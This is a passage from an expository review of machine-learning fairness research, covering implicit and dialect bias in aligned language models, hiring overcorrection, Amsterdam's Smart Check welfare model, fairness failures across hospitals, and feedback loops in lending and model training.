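*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where alignment seemed to make implicit bias worse. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts and gave them to the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. In explicit prompts, they asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for guilt and innocence. The researchers kept the explicit and implicit versions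 similar in length, wording and content.

| Share of answers biased against "black" | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model treats "black" in a word-pairing task as a colour, so it does not apply the safeguards it learned for questions about race. Two variations of the implicit prompts fit this explanation. Telling the model that the words were colours left the share of biased answers almost unchanged, at 93.6%. Replacing "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake reduced the share to 38.5%.

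They looked for the mechanism inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, by copying its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a word). They took the activations for "black" and "white" from a word-pairing prompt and inserted them into a second prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The score was

increase in P(colour) − increase in P(race)

The aligned model scored 0.188, nearly identical to the 0.189 for prompts that were openly about colours. With names it scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context was clear. The base model scored −0.022, so it leaned neither way.

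If this explanation is right, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the word-pairing prompts. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the insertion worked best in the model's early layers. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly meant race, which cut biased answers to 42.4%. Explicit bias fell too, from 61.1% to 11.5%, when they changed only the early layers. When they changed all the layers, the model gave no clear answer to about 17% of questions, compared with 4% when they changed only the early layers.

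The activation experiment is a cleaner test than the fine-tuning experiment, because the fine-tuning examples included statements about racial disparities at work. Those examples may have taught the model what the words meant and also to avoid stereotypes. Neither experiment observed the safeguards directly. The 8B model also had far more explicit bias after alignment than the 70B model, so the two models may not work in the same way.

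The colour explanation also raises doubts about whether the 91.4% measures racial bias. A model that takes "black" as a colour may pair it with "guilty" because of the colour's connotations in English. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if a reader could plausibly understand it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for text that people will read. But the result with names suggests the same model would not necessarily treat a person with a typically Black name worse.

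### Whether alignment strengthens the associations

Another experiment from the same year found no increase in implicit bias. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) aligned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, using direct preference optimisation on a public dataset of harmless and harmful answers. They measured both kinds of bias every 100 training steps. Explicit bias fell to nearly zero, while implicit bias stayed within a stable range.

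The two results may differ because of the tests. Zhao and colleagues used typically Black and white names in their race test, so the model could not mistake race for colour. They also changed only one thing, whereas Meta's post-training of Llama 3 covered many skills besides avoiding prejudice. But their models were tiny, and they found that implicit bias rises with size. Meta's largest base model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.03 for explicit bias and 0.72 for implicit bias on a scale from 0 to 1.

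Their results also varied widely by topic. In six well-known aligned models, implicit scores for gender and occupation ranged from 0.73 to 1.00, but those for race ranged from 0.27 to 0.46. A model that picked two names at random from five Black and five white ones would score about 0.28, so this test provides only weak evidence of implicit racial bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found the same split between explicit and implicit answers about transgender people. Models showed no bias when asked directly but usually paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

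Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes reduces the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used a word-association test on 15 stereotypes, with scores from −1 to 1. With reasoning, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1. It fell from 0.41 to 0.13 for OpenAI's models, but this compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

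Reasoning had the least effect on words for skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people, which is consistent with the colour explanation for Llama 3.

### Comparing dialects side by side

Hofmann and colleagues had shown their models one text at a time, but an employer who ranks applicants needs to compare them. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets and asked three aligned models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured the bias on each trait as

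d = average difference between the two versions / standard deviation of the differences

All three models rated the standard versions of the tweets more favourably, and the bias generally grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the effect size (d) exceeded 0.5 on eight traits when it rated tweets separately and on 11 when it compared them. LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-4.0-mini also showed larger gaps on most traits when comparing tweets. Other versions of Llama showed smaller effects in side-by-side comparisons, so the increase may not occur in every model.

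As a fairness intervention, Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the score that the model had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the bias shrank on about half of the traits and grew on others. In side-by-side comparisons, which the training had not covered, it shrank on four traits and grew on eight, although most of the changes were small. A developer who tested only separate ratings could overestimate how much the intervention would reduce bias when an employer uses the model to rank people.

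Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse in comparisons, especially for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that models gave more positive answers when the prompt explicitly named African Americans. A possible explanation for the difference is that safeguards against insulting a group of people don't respond to the name of a dialect.

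*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) separated the two kinds of cue in over 24,000 responses from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more requests when users said they were Black. When requests contained features of African American English instead, the models refused almost none, but their answers were more negative about sensitive topics such as politics and religion. The researchers wrote only one instruction for each dialect, so real speakers might get different results. Still, the pattern suggests that the safeguards react mainly to explicit words for identity.

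Models can also disadvantage speakers of a dialect by changing their writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six aligned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. All six tended to continue text in standard English even when the user had written in African American English. The study calculated a "dialect direction" from the difference between paired texts and added it to the models' activations, which reduced this tendency without further training. This method worked about twice as well as the best alternative, and the models still wrote fluent standard English.

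### Corrections that affect other attributes

Reducing one bias in a language model can worsen another, as it can in classifiers. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods of correcting a single bias on ten models with one to seven billion parameters. One method added an instruction to the prompt, two removed a "bias direction" from the model's activations, and one edited its weights. The researchers applied all four after training, so their results don't show what fairness interventions during training do.

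They measured the effects with StereoSet, a test that offers a model three continuations of a sentence: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. The overall score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where L is the percentage of cases in which the model finds a relevant continuation more probable than the irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite. A perfect model has L = 100 and S = 50, which gives a score of 100.

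Chand and colleagues corrected language models for bias on one attribute (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured bias on all four. The score for the targeted attribute improved significantly in only 20.6% of 160 experiments. The scores for the other attributes worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases. For example, correcting for race lowered the score for profession by 3.2 points on average.

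However, a lower score does not always mean more stereotyping. If a correction reduces S from 60 to 55 but also reduces L from 90 to 75, the score falls from 72 to 67.5 even though the model has become less biased. Some of the damage was to the models' language ability, and small models were affected most. The religion results are less reliable because they rest on only 78 examples.

### Whether associations affect decisions

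A model may associate a group with a stereotype but not use it when better evidence is available. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this in eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, using Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Each model divided 100 points among possible answers about a person's university or school, based on surname alone. Gemini gave high-status answers 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, compared with seven more for Llama 4 Maverick.

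The models then scored detailed profiles, identical except for the surname, of applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. In five models, including Gemini and Claude, the surname's effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three models were less certain, but none of the three had a consistent bias towards elite surnames. Models with stronger associations did not reliably show more bias in their decisions, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

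This is good evidence against treating a word-association score as a measure of discrimination. It does not show that indirect cues are harmless, since it covers social class in one country and not race or dialect. The profiles also contained four kinds of relevant evidence, whereas Hofmann and colleagues' invented trials gave models only a few words to judge each defendant by. An irrelevant cue probably matters more when a model has little other information.

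### Overcorrection in hiring

When applications do state a person's group, alignment can push a model past equal treatment. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models artificial candidate profiles for 177 occupations. Ten aligned models had a matching base model. The table shows how much more or less often the models selected candidates from each group than otherwise identical candidates. These figures are calculated from the reported changes in those ten pairs, except for the last column, which comes from earlier experiments with real employers.

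| | Base models | Aligned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black compared with white candidates | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | −3% | −8% | −41% |

Alignment made all three disparities larger than they were in the base models. Compared with human employers, the aligned models reversed the racial disparity and greatly reduced the penalty for disability, but enlarged the advantage for women.

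The amplification may come partly from the models responding more to the profiles in general. Qualifications had almost no effect on the base models' choices, and alignment made that effect roughly three to five times as large. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew slightly more, about fivefold. The disability penalty grew by a factor of 2.5, so it shrank relative to the effect of qualifications.

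Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates gained less because alignment data contain less about them. They examined the safety examples used to align Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Examples supporting equal treatment of disabled people were 34% less common than those for gender and 40% less common than those for race. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a model with more such examples.

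Names produce smaller effects than stated identity. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited white candidates to interview 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white candidates. Most of the later models also favoured women.

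The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment first overcorrected and then improved. But they had no base models to compare and only one model from before 2024, so the cause is uncertain. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also found that every gender bias it detected in six models favoured women, and notes that isolating overcorrection would require comparing a base model with its aligned version. Wang and colleagues tested ten pairs that come close to this.

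The direction of the bias can also depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that most models scored non-white candidates higher than white ones when the advertisement used inclusive language. The largest gap was 2.03 points, from Gemma 3. When the wording hinted at exclusion by stressing cultural fit, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower.

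Bias can also depend on whether the model scores candidates or chooses between them. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, describes a study in which models chose the woman more often from pairs of equally qualified candidates, but gave men and women similar scores when rating each résumé alone. A forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a large gap, because the model has to reject one of two equally qualified candidates.

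Both formats have weaknesses as tests. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that choices between pairs depend heavily on the order of the résumés and on whether the model is allowed to declare a tie. When models assessed résumés one at a time, most shortlisted every candidate, and any common ethnic effect on scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. Such a test could easily miss a small bias.

The surname and hiring experiments included several models from 2026, though often the smaller versions. The dialect and word-association experiments used only models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how far their results apply to the strongest current systems.

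## Fairness that holds in training and fails in use

A developer can choose a suitable fairness measure, meet it in training, and still find a disparity once the system is in use. This can happen because the model fits its training examples so closely that it meets the measure only on them, or because the people it is used on differ from those in the training data.

### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

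MinDiff is a fairness penalty in the toolkit of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. It adds λ times the distance between the groups' scores to the ordinary prediction loss. The distance is measured only among people who have the outcome being predicted, so the penalty aims at equal opportunity. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested it by training networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs. Only 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, and networks trained without the penalty miss blond men far more often than blond women. The table shows the gap between men's and women's false negative rates on new images, in percentage points, with λ at 1.5.

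| Network width | Without MinDiff | With MinDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 9 | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.6 |

Networks with a width of about 11 or more were large enough to label every training image correctly. Because such a network makes no errors on the training data, the gap there is zero and the penalty has nothing to correct. One large network reached this point after about 20,000 of 48,000 training steps. On new images, the large networks still had gaps of over 40 points.

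The same problem can affect any penalty based on errors. A penalty for demographic parity should avoid it, because women in CelebA are blond more often than men, so even a perfect network would label them blond at different rates.

The remedy is to keep the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Developers can stop training early, or use a method called flooding, which replaces the prediction loss L with

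|L − b| + b

where b is a small positive number. Whenever L falls below b, training pushes it back up, so some errors remain for the penalty to work on. To compare these options, Veldanda and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each sex that kept the gap within 10 points, then measured the overall error. For the largest network it was 5.8% without MinDiff, 6.1% with MinDiff alone, and 4.7% with MinDiff and either early stopping or flooding. On a second dataset, which shows birds against land or water, flooding helped only a little and early stopping worked better, so a developer may have to try several methods.

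Measuring the gap on images held back from training is enough to reveal this failure. But those images come from the same source as the training images, so testing on them can't show what will happen when the population changes.

### Which gaps carry over to a new population

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give conditions under which a disparity stays the same when the data distribution shifts. The gap in selection rates does not change if the distribution of features within each group stays the same. The equalized-odds gap does not change if the distribution of features stays the same among each group's positive cases and among its negative cases, so a change in base rates alone can leave this gap unchanged. Both conditions can fail if a new clinic uses a different camera, or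 if the training records cover only some of the people the model will be used on.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had only partial records when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had previously selected them by hand, and over half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a mistaken flag burdens even applicants who eventually get the benefit. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of tests the city ran on its own data for a team of journalists.

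Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Over half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on the opinions of the staff who assigned them.

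The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table gives this and other measures for the first model. "Innocent" here means that an application did not warrant investigation.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
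|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of innocent applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. Among flagged applicants, however, the flag was more often wrong for those who were Dutch, as the last row shows.

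The city then reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, this nearly equalized the false positive shares between the two groups, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But such weights push towards equal selection rates, so they did not guarantee equal false positive shares on other data.

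The first model already flagged innocent full-time parents more often than other innocent applicants, and reweighting widened this gap. The city missed it because its own bias analysis did not cover parenthood.

In a 2023 pilot, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists April to July. The table shows which groups had the higher false positive share at each stage.

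| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that these were barely more likely than before to find a problem. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the number of people wrongly flagged probably rose.

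The city's evaluation was inconclusive on bias. The official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The pilot's manager had wanted about another year of testing. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had already called for the project to end in March 2022, and the city council agreed to stop it in April 2024.

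### What could have reversed the gap

The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the results for sex suggest that something else was also involved. The city did not reweight by sex. The reweighted model still put men at a disadvantage in tests, but in the pilot it put women at a disadvantage instead. Whatever reversed that gap could also have reversed the gap between nationalities.

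Chance is one possible explanation. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and 98 women (12.2%). If the model's true error rates were the same for both sexes, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the ratio would be almost the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 30. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of wrong flags in each group as well as the 22% figure. Several gaps reversed together, which seems to make chance less likely, but the groups overlap. For example, every Dutch applicant also counts as having a Western nationality.

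A change in base rates could also have altered the result, because

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The first model's figures imply base rates of 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. At those base rates, a model with false positive rates of 30% and 40% would wrongly flag 16% of each group. If 90% of both groups were innocent in the pilot, the same model would wrongly flag 27% of Dutch and 36% of non-Dutch applicants. That would disadvantage non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot disadvantaged Dutch applicants. A general fall in base rates alone therefore cannot explain the reversal.

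A more plausible explanation is that innocent applicants in the pilot had different features from those in the training data, which covered only people who had already been investigated. The innocent non-Dutch people in that data may have looked more suspicious on paper than innocent non-Dutch applicants usually do. Reweighting would then have lowered non-Dutch scores more than needed for applicants in general. This would be a case of the residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou described.

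The cut-off may also have contributed. Lighthouse Reports thinks it was too low, because the model had learned from data with far more positive cases than the city would normally see. Groups with equal false positive shares at one cut-off can have unequal shares at another. Suppose 10% of each group are innocent people who score above the cut-off, and another 12% of Dutch applicants but only 6% of non-Dutch applicants are innocent people who score just below it. Lowering the cut-off slightly would then raise the false positive shares to 22% and 16%.

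If the city kept the scores, it can test this explanation without another pilot. A higher cut-off only removes people from the flagged group, and staff have already checked everyone in that group. The city can therefore calculate the false positive share at any higher cut-off from its existing records.

Finally, the apparent bias may have come partly from the staff who checked the flags. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would have counted fewer of the flags on those applicants as mistakes, and Dutch applicants would have seemed to be wrongly flagged more often. This might also help explain why the caseworkers' results and the pilot showed the same pattern for nationality.

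To separate these explanations, the city would have needed to run the first model on the same applications. Without that comparison, the pilot shows that equality in the tests did not carry over to live use, but it does not show that reweighting made the nationality gap worse than it would otherwise have been. The result for parents is better evidence that the intervention caused harm, because it comes from comparing the model before and after reweighting. That comparison is still inexact, because the city could not fully reproduce its original split between training and test data.

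The pilot also provided no reliable comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process. When the project ended, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

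### Models moved between hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues compared a model with and without a correction in a new population. They built the model using data from 17,641 patients in the general units of a Boston hospital, to predict whether patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They then applied it to 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. Before any correction, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both sets of units.

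They then adjusted the model's outputs to achieve equalized odds by age in the general units. This cut the accuracy gap to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units, where the equalized-odds gap also grew from 0.05 to 0.16. A likely reason is that the original model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units but better in the cardiac units. A correction that helped this age group in the general units would have added to its advantage in the cardiac units.

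This result is stronger evidence than Amsterdam's that a correction can widen a gap in a new population, because the comparison uses the same patients. However, Schrouff and colleagues applied the correction after training, so the result does not directly show what an intervention during training would do.

A gap can also grow without any intervention. The same researchers trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs taken in the United States, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted the model as correct if the right condition was among its top three predictions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 points. A developer who had added a fairness intervention and seen only the second figure might have blamed the intervention for a gap caused by the change of population.

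To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues first compared the age and sex of the patients in the two sets of cases. They then reweighted the patients to match on age and sex, and compared how common each condition was. Finally, they matched on condition as well and compared the images. All three comparisons showed differences. For instance, the Colombian patients were older, and some conditions were more common among them. This kind of test needs labelled cases from the new site, and it can miss a real change if the sample is small.

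In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five other methods, some designed to reduce bias, and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Some methods worked well on the Boston data. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points in false negative rates between the youngest and oldest adults, and the best interventions closed it with little loss of overall performance.

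Overall performance carried over to other data much more reliably than fairness did. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute, Yang and colleagues checked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps on the other data. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, where models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were weak. In the other eight, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere.

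Fairness can fail to carry over because a change of hospital affects one group more than another. The relation is

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate

In one example, a model trained at Stanford misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, this rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that measurements at Stanford alone could not have revealed.

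Developers who cannot get data from the new hospital have to choose a model using the original data alone. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Picking the model whose internal representation contained the least information about patients' protected attributes worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training produced the smallest gaps on average in the outside datasets. In the X-ray models of Parikh and colleagues, sex was still easy to recover after adversarial training, so reducing such information may help even when some remains. The results for race are less certain than those for age and sex, because only one of the outside datasets recorded race.

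## How decisions change people and later data

Decisions can also change the population they are made about. A borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. Most fairness measures cover a single round of decisions, as *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out, so they can show equal treatment in that round while the groups grow further apart. The evidence for this comes from mathematical models and simulations, some of which start from real credit scores or court records. None of it comes from following people after a deployed system had judged them.

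### When an extra loan does harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending. In their simulations, repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points, default lowers it by 150, and people who get no loan keep the score they had. If a borrower's chance of repaying is ρ, the average change is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

The average change in a borrower's score is zero when the probability of repayment, ρ, is two thirds. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses 15 points on average (0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150), even though they will probably repay.

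A lender approves people from the highest score down. The table shows the effect on an invented group of 1,000 people as the lender approves more of them.

| Chance of repaying | People | Average change per borrower | Group's average change if everyone down to this row gets a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 70% | 200 | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 200 | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 50% | 200 | −37.5 | +1.5 |
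| 40% | 200 | −60.0 | −10.5 |

Liu and colleagues plot the group's average change in score against its selection rate and call the result the outcome curve. Here the curve peaks at a selection rate of 40%. The average score rises at any rate below 82.5%, stays the same at 82.5% because gains and losses cancel out, and falls at higher rates.

Suppose the lender earns 1 unit on a loan that is repaid and loses 4 on a default. It breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, so without a fairness constraint it approves only the top 200 people, and the group gains 10.5 points. The group would gain more at any selection rate between 20% and 50%. Between 50% and 82.5%, it would still gain, but less than without the constraint.

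Demographic parity can put the group anywhere on this curve, because it pulls a smaller group's selection rate towards the larger group's. If the lender would approve 90% of a much larger group, demographic parity will lower the smaller group's average score by about 4.5 points. Equal opportunity is often more cautious, but neither measure is better in every case. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the unconstrained lender already approves a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

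Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity changed their average by about as much as unconstrained lending did. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was stricter with everyone, and neither constraint lowered Black borrowers' average. The scores in this simulation are real, but the researchers assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150.

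A fairness constraint is more likely to help if the lender underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group can repay, because the extra borrowers are then more likely to repay than the lender expects.

### Whether the disadvantaged group ends up better off

In *Not So Fair* (2023), Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues tested this with trained models. They used the same credit data to generate 100,000 applicants, 12% of them Black, and trained four kinds of model with five fairness constraints. In a decision tree, demographic parity cut the gap in selection rates from 49.4 percentage points to 0.5, while accuracy fell from 88.2% to 84.7%.

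Most of the constrained models nevertheless left Black applicants worse off than the baseline model did. Demographic parity had the worst effect on their credit scores. Only a constraint that equalized overall error rates did about as well as the baseline. White applicants' results hardly changed. When the researchers made Black applicants 88% of the data, the constrained models also did about as well as the baseline, which fits this pull towards the majority.

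The ranking partly reflects the choice of baseline. A model trained for accuracy approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. If borrowers gain 75 points for repaying and lose 150 for defaulting, those with a 50% to 67% chance lose points on average. The model already approves them, and lowering the cut-off further can only add to the harm. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried changes of +100 and −100, for which a 50% cut-off is the best possible one for borrowers, so no constraint could have beaten an ideal baseline. When a lender requires an 80% chance, there is far more room for extra loans that help borrowers.

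With changes of +150 for repayment and −75 for default, borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above one third. The differences between the models shrank, but demographic parity still gave the worst result. The models had only two features, credit score and race, so a lender with more information might get different results.

Some fairness interventions can benefit both the lender and the borrowers in the long run. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives conditions for this. For example, a borrower might have a 78% chance of repaying, just below the lender's 80% break-even point. The lender loses 0.10 units on average on the first loan. If the borrower repays and their chance of repaying again rises to 85%, a second loan earns 0.25 units on average. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses the second loan. The expected profit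 in the second round is therefore about 0.20 units, compared with nothing from a rejected applicant whose score stayed the same.

Under these conditions, Valdrighi and colleagues proved that a lender should give fairness more than a very small weight, because otherwise some fairer policy would do at least as well on both profit and fairness in the later round, and better on one of them. This holds if the intervention never lowers any group's approval rate. If it does lower one, the lender's gains from the disadvantaged group must also exceed its losses from the other group. The comparison leaves out the cost of the first round, which in the example is half of the later profit.

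A gain for the lender does not always benefit borrowers. A lender that measures success by the accuracy of its predictions can benefit when people default, because their lower scores make them easier to classify next time.

A lender could also aim at the outcome directly. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the selection rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the table, that rate would be 40%, if the lender can afford it. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, reach a similar conclusion for repeated selection. In their model, simple policies of investing in people can remove long-run disparities at low cost, while enforcing fairness in a single round can be expensive even when the groups are almost identical. Both proposals would require the lender to estimate how decisions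 affect people.

### When decisions shape the next training set

Decisions also determine which outcomes get recorded. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. The police have ten patrols, each of which finds five offences a week wherever it goes. If a model sends all ten to the district with more recorded crime, the totals are 110 and 40 after one week and 160 and 40 after two. If it divides the patrols in proportion to the records, the totals after one week are 90 and 60. The first district's share stays at 60% every week, so collecting more data never corrects the original error.

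The model will seem to work, because the police keep finding crime where it sends them. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a proposed correction that adjusts arrest counts for the intensity of policing. With six patrols in one district and four in the other, dividing each week's new offences by the number of patrols gives five per patrol in both districts. But if all ten patrols are in one district, the other produces no new data to adjust. According to the survey, policing software is generally proprietary, so it is unclear whether any deployed system learns from arrests.

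A fairness intervention changes the records too. In the lending table, a lender that approves only the top 200 people records a 90% repayment rate for the group. If an intervention raises the number of loans to 600, the recorded rate falls to 73%, although nobody in the group has become less reliable. A later model that relies on group averages, or on proxies for them, could then treat the whole group as riskier. A model that uses individual scores could benefit, because it can learn from 400 people whose outcomes the lender would not otherwise have seen.

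According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), decisions that alter outcomes change the data immediately, while decisions that alter who appears in the data change it after a delay. A check soon after launch could miss the delayed effect.

### Models trained on the output of other models

The feedback is more direct when one model's output becomes the next model's training data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained sequences of image classifiers, each learning from labels supplied by the one before. On two datasets of digits, coloured to create artificial groups, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the gaps in selection rates and equalized odds grew. Yet each classifier appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair when the researchers tested it against its predecessor's labels instead of the original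 ones.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained the image generator on its own pictures, and the minority group eventually disappeared from the celebrity photographs it generated. This was close to a worst case, because each version learned only from the previous version's output. Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the group's decline considerably.

Wyllie and colleagues tested an intervention that filled each training batch as evenly as possible from every combination of group and label. When they retrained only the classifiers, the intervention reduced unfairness on three of four datasets. It did not help on FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, because the generator produced too few adequate images of most racial groups. On one of the digit datasets, the equalized-odds gap began to grow after 15 generations while the gap in selection rates kept shrinking.

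In one test on coloured digits, the researchers chose the real half of the data to match the previous classifier's predictions, imitating users who leave a system that serves them badly. Without intervention, the minority's share of the real data shrank. Balancing the classifier's batches reversed this, which gave the image generator more balanced data.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) links lower amplification to model outputs that resemble samples from the training data. In the earlier cooking example, if a model labels every cook a woman, 100% of the cooks in the next model's training data would be labeled women. If it labels 67% of cooks as women, as in its own training data, the next model's data would have the same share.

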